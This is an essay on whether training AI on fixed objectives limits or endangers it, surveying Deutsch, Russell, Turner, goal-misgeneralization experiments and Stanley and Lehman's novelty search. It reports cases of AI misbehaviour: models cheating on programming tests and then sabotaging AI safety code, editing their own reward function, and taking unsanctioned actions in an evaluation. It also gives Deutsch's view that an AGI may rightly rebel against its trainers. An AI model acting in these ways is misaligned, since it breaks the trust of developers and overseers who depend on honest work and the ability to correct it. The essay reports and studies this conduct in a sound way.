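Deutsch's argument is partly moral. He thinks an AGI would be a person with full human rights, so creating one is more like raising a child than writing a program. Building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess would, in his view, be as wrong as raising a child to lack the mental capacity to choose a path in life. He calls a stream of external rewards and punishments "poison" to an AGI, as it is to creative thought in people. He thinks an AGI treated this way would have a right to rebel, and that sooner or later some would.

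Deutsch doesn't say that present AI systems suffer under their training. He thinks a chess engine is not a disabled AGI, and that narrowing its range of possible thoughts does it no harm. He told Pinker that he would not want to lose ChatGPT.

The moral claim is in some tension with the claim about capability. Reward training can only wrong someone who exists, so if it can never produce an AGI, developers who train a network this way wrong nobody. If it can produce one, it may wrong the resulting person, but Deutsch's conclusion about capability is false. Both claims could be true if developers created an AGI by some other method and then subjected it to rewards and punishments.

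A process might also create a person gradually. Patel asked Deutsch why researchers who evolved an AGI in a simulation couldn't avoid cruelty by stopping as soon as a general intelligence appeared. Deutsch replied that there would be no clear moment when suffering began to matter. According to his theory of prehistory, the first creative beings would already be suffering while they used all their creativity to copy their elders. The same worry would apply to reinforcement learning if it produced creativity gradually.

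Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?*, a blog post about the essay, asked what would follow if people enslaved AIs no more than nature has enslaved us to drives such as sex and status. Deutsch can answer that people are able to resist those drives. But then training a system with rewards is wrong only if it makes a goal impossible to resist. Developers could in principle use rewards and still leave the system as free to reconsider the resulting goals as people are to reconsider their instincts.

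Pinker doubted that a computer would feel anything, and thought nobody could ever find out. Deutsch replied that a computer can simulate everything a brain does, including its chemistry, so anyone who says something would be missing believes in a mind separate from the body. Whether an AGI has feelings matters for its rights, but not for whether training can produce one, because a system without feelings might or might not be able to revise its goals.

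### Stuart Russell's complaint about safety

Like Deutsch, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to fixed objectives, but his concern is safety. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the usual approach to AI, giving a machine an objective to pursue, becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. People can't write down everything they care about, so a very capable machine may sacrifice whatever they left out to achieve the objective. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

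Deutsch therefore expects a machine that can't revise its goal to get stuck, while Russell fears that it will achieve that goal. If Deutsch is right, a fixed goal limits how dangerous the machine can be, though even a narrow program can do harm.

Russell proposes to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He and his colleagues analysed a simple case, in which a machine can either act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose that, as far as the machine can tell, its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of costing them 10. The expected value of acting at once is

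0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person knows which it is and stops only the harmful plan, the expected value of waiting is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. If it were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

*misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism* argues that Deutsch ends up close to Russell, because both want machines to go on learning about values. But Deutsch and Russell disagree about whose values the machine should follow. Russell's machine can revise its beliefs about what people want, but never questions whether to give it to them. Deutsch would say that this goal is as fixed as a chess program's goal of checkmate, and that an AGI built to serve it would be a slave.

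## What goals trained systems pursue

Deutsch and Russell both worry about machines that pursue the goal their developers gave them. The fourth step of the fixed-goal objection is the stronger claim that training a system towards an objective always gives it a goal it can't revise. Researchers can test part of this claim by training a system towards one objective and observing what it does when circumstances change.

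### Reward as a cause of habits

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes what a system does without becoming what the system aims at. His case rests on how common methods of reinforcement learning change the weights. In the simplest of them, the change after an action is

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇θ is the direction of change in the weights θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. R affects only the size of the change. A reward of 10 changes the weights ten times as much as a reward of 1 would, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. The network doesn't need to receive R as an input or represent it anywhere.

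Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It has no habit of seeking the button, and if it aims at tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying. A system that aimed at reward would reliably choose reward over finishing the task when it could have only one.

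Turner later limited the argument to methods like the one above. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. AlphaZero is an obvious candidate, because during play it searches for moves that lead to a win, which is also what earned it reward in training.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He had said that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward because a system has none early on, but language models encounter text about reward during pretraining. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it by itself. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a model could edit its own reward function and did so in well under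 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. He distinguishes reward-seeking from cheating on programming tests, which models often do, since a model can find a shortcut to a passing result without pursuing the reward that follows.

### The coin at the end of the level

The classic experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. But in every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

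For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so the rewards did not show which one mattered. Marcus's binary numbers were ambiguous in the same way, since 1110 fitted the training examples as well as 1111 did.

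Langosco and colleagues got similar results in three other settings:

| What earned reward | What changed at the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow line in a maze | The maze held a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
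| Opening chests with keys, when keys were scarce | Keys were twice as common as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the game with keys, the agent sometimes spent the rest of its time trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

The CoinRun agent might have learned either to run to the right or to head for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going. But the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them.

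Langosco and colleagues offer a test of whether behaviour such as running to the right counts as pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of a system's path, that the system is pursuing an outcome or that it is only carrying out fixed reactions. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that the system was pursuing an outcome when its path led to where the target used to be, and about 7 per cent when it followed a memorised route and then got stuck. "Goal" here has Pinker's sense of a state that a system works to reach, which doesn't require the system to have reasons.

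Developers can bring the learned goal closer to the training objective. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that came to pursue the coin by continuing to learn in the test levels, where it received no information about reward.

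These results show that a learned goal can differ from the training objective, but not that it is any less fixed. The CoinRun agent kept running past coins without changing course. Deutsch could say that it was just as limited as a chess engine, and that its developers were only wrong about which goal it was limited to.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

A language model's training is so much broader that it is harder to say whether the model has a learned goal at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ²:

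P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has value 1, y has value 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

No set of values can fit the answers of a model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow, including some that nobody intended, such as valuing AIs above people.

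Their method treats leftover inconsistencies as random noise. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) objects to the idea that each model has one set of values, arguing that a model's preferences change with its deployment context. It cites earlier studies in which models' answers to questionnaires shifted with the prompt's language, the question order and the reply format. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that moral preferences that look stable under one phrasing become inconsistent across several.

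People's choices depend on wording too, so this doesn't prove that the models have no preferences. A more serious problem is that the preferences may have little effect on what a model does. In an experiment described in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers first measured how each model ranked a set of outcomes. The models then did tasks whose stated consequence was an outcome they had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which consequence had been stated found the work no better when it was one the model preferred. The models could do better, since directly telling them to make an effort changed the quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

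A consistent ranking that has no effect on the model's work is not yet a learned goal. The assigned goal, here an instruction to try harder, had far more influence.

### How cheating spread

Reinforcement learning can also produce tendencies that nobody rewarded. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program stop early with the signal that normally means success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such tricks worked.

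At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways that had earned it no reward. In tests, it cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers gave it work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12 per cent of attempts.

The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. The rewards were the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from how the prompt described the cheating. The experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks where those tricks worked. Even so, it shows that knowing exactly what a developer rewarded may not be enough to work out what the model learned to do.

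### Agents without a task

If trained systems can choose goals of their own, this should be easiest to see when nobody has assigned one. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. Each agent could write to a memory and message a human operator, but it could not affect anything else. Each agent was told in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's notes from one cycle became its starting point for the next.

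In seven runs, the agents set themselves projects. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started from the behaviour of ants, proposed a search algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and then found four bugs. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the other seven, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

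What the agent chose to do depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the training data and doesn't take them as signs of self-awareness. His prompt also described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so it did have a broad task.

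With less encouragement, agents mostly did nothing useful. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained real work, including decisions awaiting review and gaps in the records. Of 2,400 runs, 1,800 had an open-ended prompt such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs, but produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. In 80.3 per cent, they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. In a typical run, one small Llama model spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders. It also created four empty folders and wrote the same trivial file three times.

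When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, the share of runs that produced something rose to 86 per cent. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no means of asking for one, so some of the idleness may come from the set-up. The set-up clearly matters, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in the two studies. It kept busy for all ten cycles in each of Szeider's runs, but produced something in only 32 per cent of its open-ended runs with the public-service files.

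*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares models' choices with people's, which neither of the earlier studies does. It uses a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes gave clues to others. Nobody told the players that they would later be tested on all the recipes, so they had no outside reason to learn more than one recipe.

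The 175 human players mostly learned anyway. They moved between potions, and many went back over recipes they already knew. They brewed the chosen potion correctly on 40 per cent of turns during the game and scored 64 per cent on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse on the test, because they tended to find one easy recipe and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception: it scored nearly perfectly on the test and tried hard potions as readily as people did. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed which goals most of them chose, and GPT-5.4 showed the same overall pattern when tested on the version of the game that people had played.

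Other studies found similar weaknesses. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) could carry out tasks it had set itself, but it tended to set the same ones repeatedly. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents that ran for long periods and could talk to one another. At first they did almost nothing except react, and they still started few activities of their own as more agents joined. In response, the researchers removed instructions that discouraged autonomy and introduced a basic income of $15 a day, among other changes.

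One finding supports Deutsch's suspicion that training for set tasks narrows a mind. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment agents discovered when they had no task, and found that reinforcement learning on tasks can make them worse at exploring. Developers have also built agents that are rewarded for exploring, which seek novelty or invent goals and practise them. But *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that an engineered signal, such as prediction error or novelty, still defines these agents' progress. Deutsch would call that another fixed goal. Tyre could answer that evolution gave people their curiosity in much the same way.

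These studies can't establish what the strongest systems would do. Szeider, Kozachek and Srivastava, and Molinaro and colleagues all used models older and weaker than those of autumn 2026, and differences between models were large in all three studies.

### Who chooses the research question

Research is a more demanding test because a good researcher has to decide which problems are worth solving. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It works under human direction, and OpenAI said that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

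In a September 2026 post, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and humans still supervised the work. A system can lead a project in this sense even if somebody else decided the project was worth doing.

Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the AI laboratories, tested whether agents can do open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way.

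Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and newer models may do better. The design also doesn't test the ability that matters most to Deutsch, which is telling when a different goal would be better. The agents had to decide how to investigate a question, but people had chosen the question, as they had for most of the new mathematical proofs. If the agents had succeeded, they would have shown only that a system can find its own way to an assigned goal.

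### What is left of the fourth step

CoinRun and Anthropic's cheating experiment weaken the fourth step of the fixed-goal objection, because they show that a system doesn't always adopt the objective its developers trained it towards. Deutsch can't infer from a predetermined training target what goal a network has, or even that it has a single goal.

But a system can depart from its assigned goal without choosing another for reasons. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin its developers wanted it to reach, and it had no reason for doing so. OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions during an evaluation in July 2026, and METR inferred that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If METR is right, the agents broke the rules while still focused on their score, which is close to the narrowness Deutsch describes.

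One of Szeider's runs comes closer to what Deutsch has in mind. Claude Opus 4.1 was using Gödel's theorems about the limits of mathematical proof to explore its own identity when the operator challenged the connection. The model wrote that it had a tendency towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections", and turned to scientific theories instead. It appeared to change its goal in response to criticism, but the criticism came from a person, and a language model can give a sensible reason for changing course even if that reason didn't cause the change. In o3's project on ants, the model itself criticised the algorithm and the code, but it didn't question whether the project was worth pursuing.

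These experiments can't refute the second and third steps, which say that a general intelligence must be able to revise any of its goals, because those steps are about what general intelligence requires and the systems tested may not be generally intelligent. The evidence does undermine Deutsch's reason for thinking that training can't produce a mind that revises its own goals, but it includes no clear example of training that has produced one.

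## Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman on search without an objective

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to fixed goals for a practical reason. They argue that a search for something ambitious often fails because it rewards progress towards that thing. Deutsch's objection is that a mind must be able to revise its goals. Stanley and Lehman want to keep neural networks, which most of their experiments use, but to search for good ones in a different way.

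Training a network is a search in this sense, since it looks through possible weights for a set that scores well. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley suggest that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved" in machine learning as a whole.

### Stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman call a measure of progress deceptive if it points away from the goal. A Chinese finger trap, for example, is a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull, so they have to push their fingers further in before they can get them out. Stanley and Lehman call the intermediate results that lead to a goal stepping stones, and they think the stepping stones to a distant goal rarely resemble it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is as a guide.

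Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and chose one or more as parents. The software then produced a new set with small random changes. The site set no target, and its visitors found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull and a butterfly.

In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley described a program that replaced the visitors and selected whichever pictures looked most like a chosen Picbreeder image. After 30,000 generations the results were still terrible. The skull's ancestors had not looked like skulls, so a program that selected for likeness to a skull would have discarded them. Visitors had kept these pictures because they found them interesting for other reasons.

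### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced an algorithm that ignores the goal and rewards whatever is new. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run every network in the population and record a description of its behaviour, such as where a robot ended up.
2. Measure how far each behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
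3. Add a behaviour to the archive if it is unusual enough.
4. Breed the next population from the networks with the most unusual behaviour.

The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and the experimenter chooses k and the distance measure. Suppose k is 3 and the measure is the squared distance between the places where two robots stopped. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. One that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 metres from its nearest neighbours, scores about 122. The second robot reproduces, whether or not it is closer to the exit.

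### The maze experiment

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared novelty search with goal-directed search on a simulated robot in mazes. The robot could sense the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned these readings into movements. An evolutionary method called NEAT bred the networks, starting with simple ones and occasionally adding units and connections. The experiment used three versions of the search, which differed only in how they chose parents. One favoured robots that stopped somewhere new, another favoured robots that stopped close to the goal, and the third chose at random. Each version had 40 runs in each maze, with up to 250,000 robots tested per run.

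| Rule for choosing parents | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Random choice | 21 | 4 |

Goal-directed search took about three times as many trials as novelty search in the medium maze and did no better than chance in the hard maze.

Goal-directed search got stuck because the hard maze has blind alleys that lead towards the goal. The score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. If the constant is 300, a robot that stops in a blind alley 40 units from the goal scores 260. A robot that has found the true route but stops 150 units from the goal scores 150, so selection eliminates it, and the population crowds into the alley. Under novelty search, robots earn little reward for stopping in the alley once several others have stopped there.

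Someone with a map could have fixed the score by measuring distance along the route instead of in a straight line. The experiment therefore shows that a bad measure of progress can hinder a search, but not that goals themselves are harmful. Lehman and Stanley would answer that for a really ambitious problem, nobody knows the route in advance.

Lehman and Stanley got a similar but smaller effect with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and those from goal-directed search 2.88. Rewarding distance favoured robots that fell forwards as far as possible. Once novelty search had used up the ways of falling over, only robots that stayed upright could do something new.

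### What novelty search can't do

The maze had outer walls, so a robot could stop in only a limited number of places. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the walls, robots could wander off into empty space and score well by stopping somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. Most of the problems people want AI to solve are more like the open maze. For example, a program that rewarded a language model for unusual text could keep rewarding new kinds of gibberish forever.

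Someone also has to decide what counts as a behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its stopping place because they knew the task was to reach a place, so the search used some knowledge of the goal. Novelty search worked about as well when they recorded 200 points along the robot's path, and it usually still worked when they divided the maze into a coarse grid. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the number of successful runs fell to 11 of 40, because robots in different parts of the maze counted as doing the same thing.

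Novelty search also doesn't select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its results with an ordinary objective, or rewarding both novelty and progress. They explicitly deny that novelty search is better in general.

The maze result doesn't transfer easily to deep learning. Pretraining loss has kept falling as models have grown, whereas the robots got stuck in the blind alley. In more recent work, Stanley and Lehman accept that training can reach its objective but question what kind of network it produces.

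### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, returned to the Picbreeder skull. The network that draws the skull takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. They took a second network with the same layout but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method in deep learning, to match the original network's colour at each pixel. It learned to draw an effectively identical skull.

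So by 2025 a search aimed directly at the skull could succeed, although Stanley's slides had presented such searches as hopeless. The earlier searches had used evolution, while this one used gradient descent, which is much better at matching a known target. But this search could copy the skull only because Picbreeder's visitors had already found it.

The two networks were very different inside. Each unit's output across all the pixels forms a picture, so the researchers could look at every step. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later units added features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves didn't match until the final layer. Changing one weight of the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the copy produced only meaningless distortions.

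Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, here symmetry, in several disconnected places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They think the order of discovery explains the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so the skull inherited a single mechanism for drawing both sides. Gradient descent trained the copy directly on the finished picture, which it could reproduce without that mechanism.

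The comparison shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in how easily someone could build on them. A benchmark that scores only outputs therefore could not distinguish the two skull networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same difference as one between networks that behave identically under observation but differently when someone intervenes on their parts.

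The cause of the difference is much harder to establish. Picbreeder had no target, but it also had human visitors, who like symmetry, and used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which NEAT was given Picbreeder images as targets and ran without human help. It produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that having no target mattered more than the algorithm, but it doesn't separate the effect of having no target from that of the visitors' taste.

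The result is harder to apply to language models, and Kumar and colleagues call the analogy imperfect. The copy learned one picture and gained nothing from storing symmetry only once. A language model has to add numbers in countless contexts, so it would benefit more from learning one general method. This fits their own example, in which GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. They reply that GPT-4 may have learned a single method or just more separate ones, and it's impossible to tell which from its answers.

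They have some evidence from inside trained networks. Later work on Othello-GPT, the network that keeps track of the board, found that it does so partly with narrow rules about particular squares. Anthropic researchers found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule of thumb for numbers of roughly that size. These results make fracture in large models plausible, but they don't show that it limits what the models can discover. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little training data. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 count against a severe version of this prediction, though a model with a tidier structure might have found them with less searching.

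### Novel and learnable

Researchers call a search open-ended if it keeps producing interesting new things without heading for a final goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned this loose idea into a definition. They imagine a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

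- Novelty: for any t and any later T, some artifact T′ after T has a higher expected error, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, studying more artifacts lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an engineer has studied ten designs and predicts the 20th with an error of 5 and the 30th with an error of 7. The designs are becoming more surprising. If studying five more designs cuts the error for the 20th to 3, the engineer is also learning from them. A television showing random static fails the first condition because it never becomes more surprising once the observer knows it is random. Switching it repeatedly to arbitrary new channels fails the second, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

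The learnability condition excludes the gibberish that a pure search for novelty might reward. But the definition depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. The definition also refers to an endless series, so nobody can confirm by observation that a system meets it. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be called open-ended up to some time limit.

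Not all of their examples support Stanley's argument. They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. Yet its reward for winning never changed. A fixed objective can evidently lead to a long series of discoveries if the opponent keeps improving, though all of AlphaGo's were about Go.

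Language models, by contrast, are general but not open-ended by this definition. They learn from a fixed body of data, so their output would eventually stop surprising an observer who had fully modelled that data. Hughes and colleagues cite Deutsch in arguing that a superhuman system will have to create and refine its own explanatory knowledge. But they think such a system may be only a few steps away, and they want to combine language models with open-ended search. Because a language model has learned from human writing, it can generate sensible variations and pick out the results people would find interesting, as Picbreeder's visitors did.

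### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built the best-known system that combines a language model with evolutionary search, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed programs. Language models then rewrite some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best join the population for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the "fitness function", the term evolutionary researchers use for an objective.

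AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, according to DAIR.AI's summary, *AlphaEvolve*. The school method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 multiplications instead of 8 for 2 × 2 matrices, so applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49. Davis, in notes on the New York University website, counts 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also mentions practical uses, such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

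AlphaEvolve borrows one idea from research on open-ended search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve balances a program's score against variety, for instance in length or complexity. A program that is the best of an unusual kind can therefore survive even if other programs score higher, and it can lead to something better.

The evaluator stays the same during a run, but people often change it between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The experts therefore do the part of the work that matters most to Deutsch, which is revising the goal.

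### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies evolutionary search to a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. An agent reads the records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own tools or procedures. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system is more likely to pick agents with higher scores and fewer descendants for further modification, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

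After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements carried over to another model and another test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent there with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the original agent scored 19 per cent with the newer model. The evolved agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. But the system improved only the software around the language model, whose weights never changed.

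Later systems let more of the process change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This could keep a stepping stone that scores badly itself but leads to good agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and improved in several domains. The paper calls the result fully open-ended. But a system that keeps changes because they improve performance still needs a measure of performance, and rewriting the procedure for making changes does not replace that measure.

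### Do these systems support Stanley?

Zhang and colleagues' results support Stanley on the value of stepping stones. Two ancestors of their best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a version of the system without an archive did worse than the full system. However, that version always modified its most recent agent, even if an earlier one had been better. The main comparison doesn't include a version that always modified the best agent so far, which would have been a fairer test. It also doesn't test search without an objective, because the full system used benchmark scores to choose parents.

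Stanley and Lehman's warning about objectives concerns ambitious goals. They don't claim that a fixed objective prevents all discovery, and they had themselves proposed combining novelty with an objective. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are consistent with this view, because they work on problems where a program can score a little better than the last one. For example, a schedule that wastes slightly less computing power is a step towards a good schedule. Nobody has a comparable score for progress towards a new theory of physics or towards AGI.

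Defenders of deep learning can answer that they don't need a score for AGI. Developers trained networks to predict text, and the networks also became useful for translation, programming and mathematics. Stanley could call this an example of a stepping stone that did not resemble what it led to. That would support his account of how research advances, but it would weaken the case against training on fixed objectives, since each of these networks was trained on one.

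A more open-ended system would also have to invent its own problems. POET, which Hughes and colleagues discuss, did this in a small simulated world. It evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that had to cross them, and sometimes moved an agent from one course to another. Agents eventually crossed courses that could not be solved by training on them directly, although Hughes and colleagues expect progress to stop once the agents can cross every kind of terrain the simulator can produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their machine could also evolve tasks alongside its agents, so that self-improvement is no longer "tied to a single objective". Kumar and colleagues also name POET as a possible model, but in 2025 they knew of no established way to combine such a process with gradient descent in large models.

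## Richard Sutton's opposite complaint, that language models have no goal

Richard Sutton complains that language models have no goal, whereas Deutsch, Stanley and Lehman think a fixed goal can hold a system back. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning, expects general intelligence to come from systems that keep learning from reward for as long as they run.

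### No right thing to say

In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton what language models were missing. Sutton answered that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". He follows John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting tokens does not change them.

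Sutton concludes that a language model can't learn from use. To learn from a conversation, a system must be able to find out whether it said the right thing, but without a goal there is "no right thing to say". In chess, for example, the goal is to win, so a move is right if it helps to do that.

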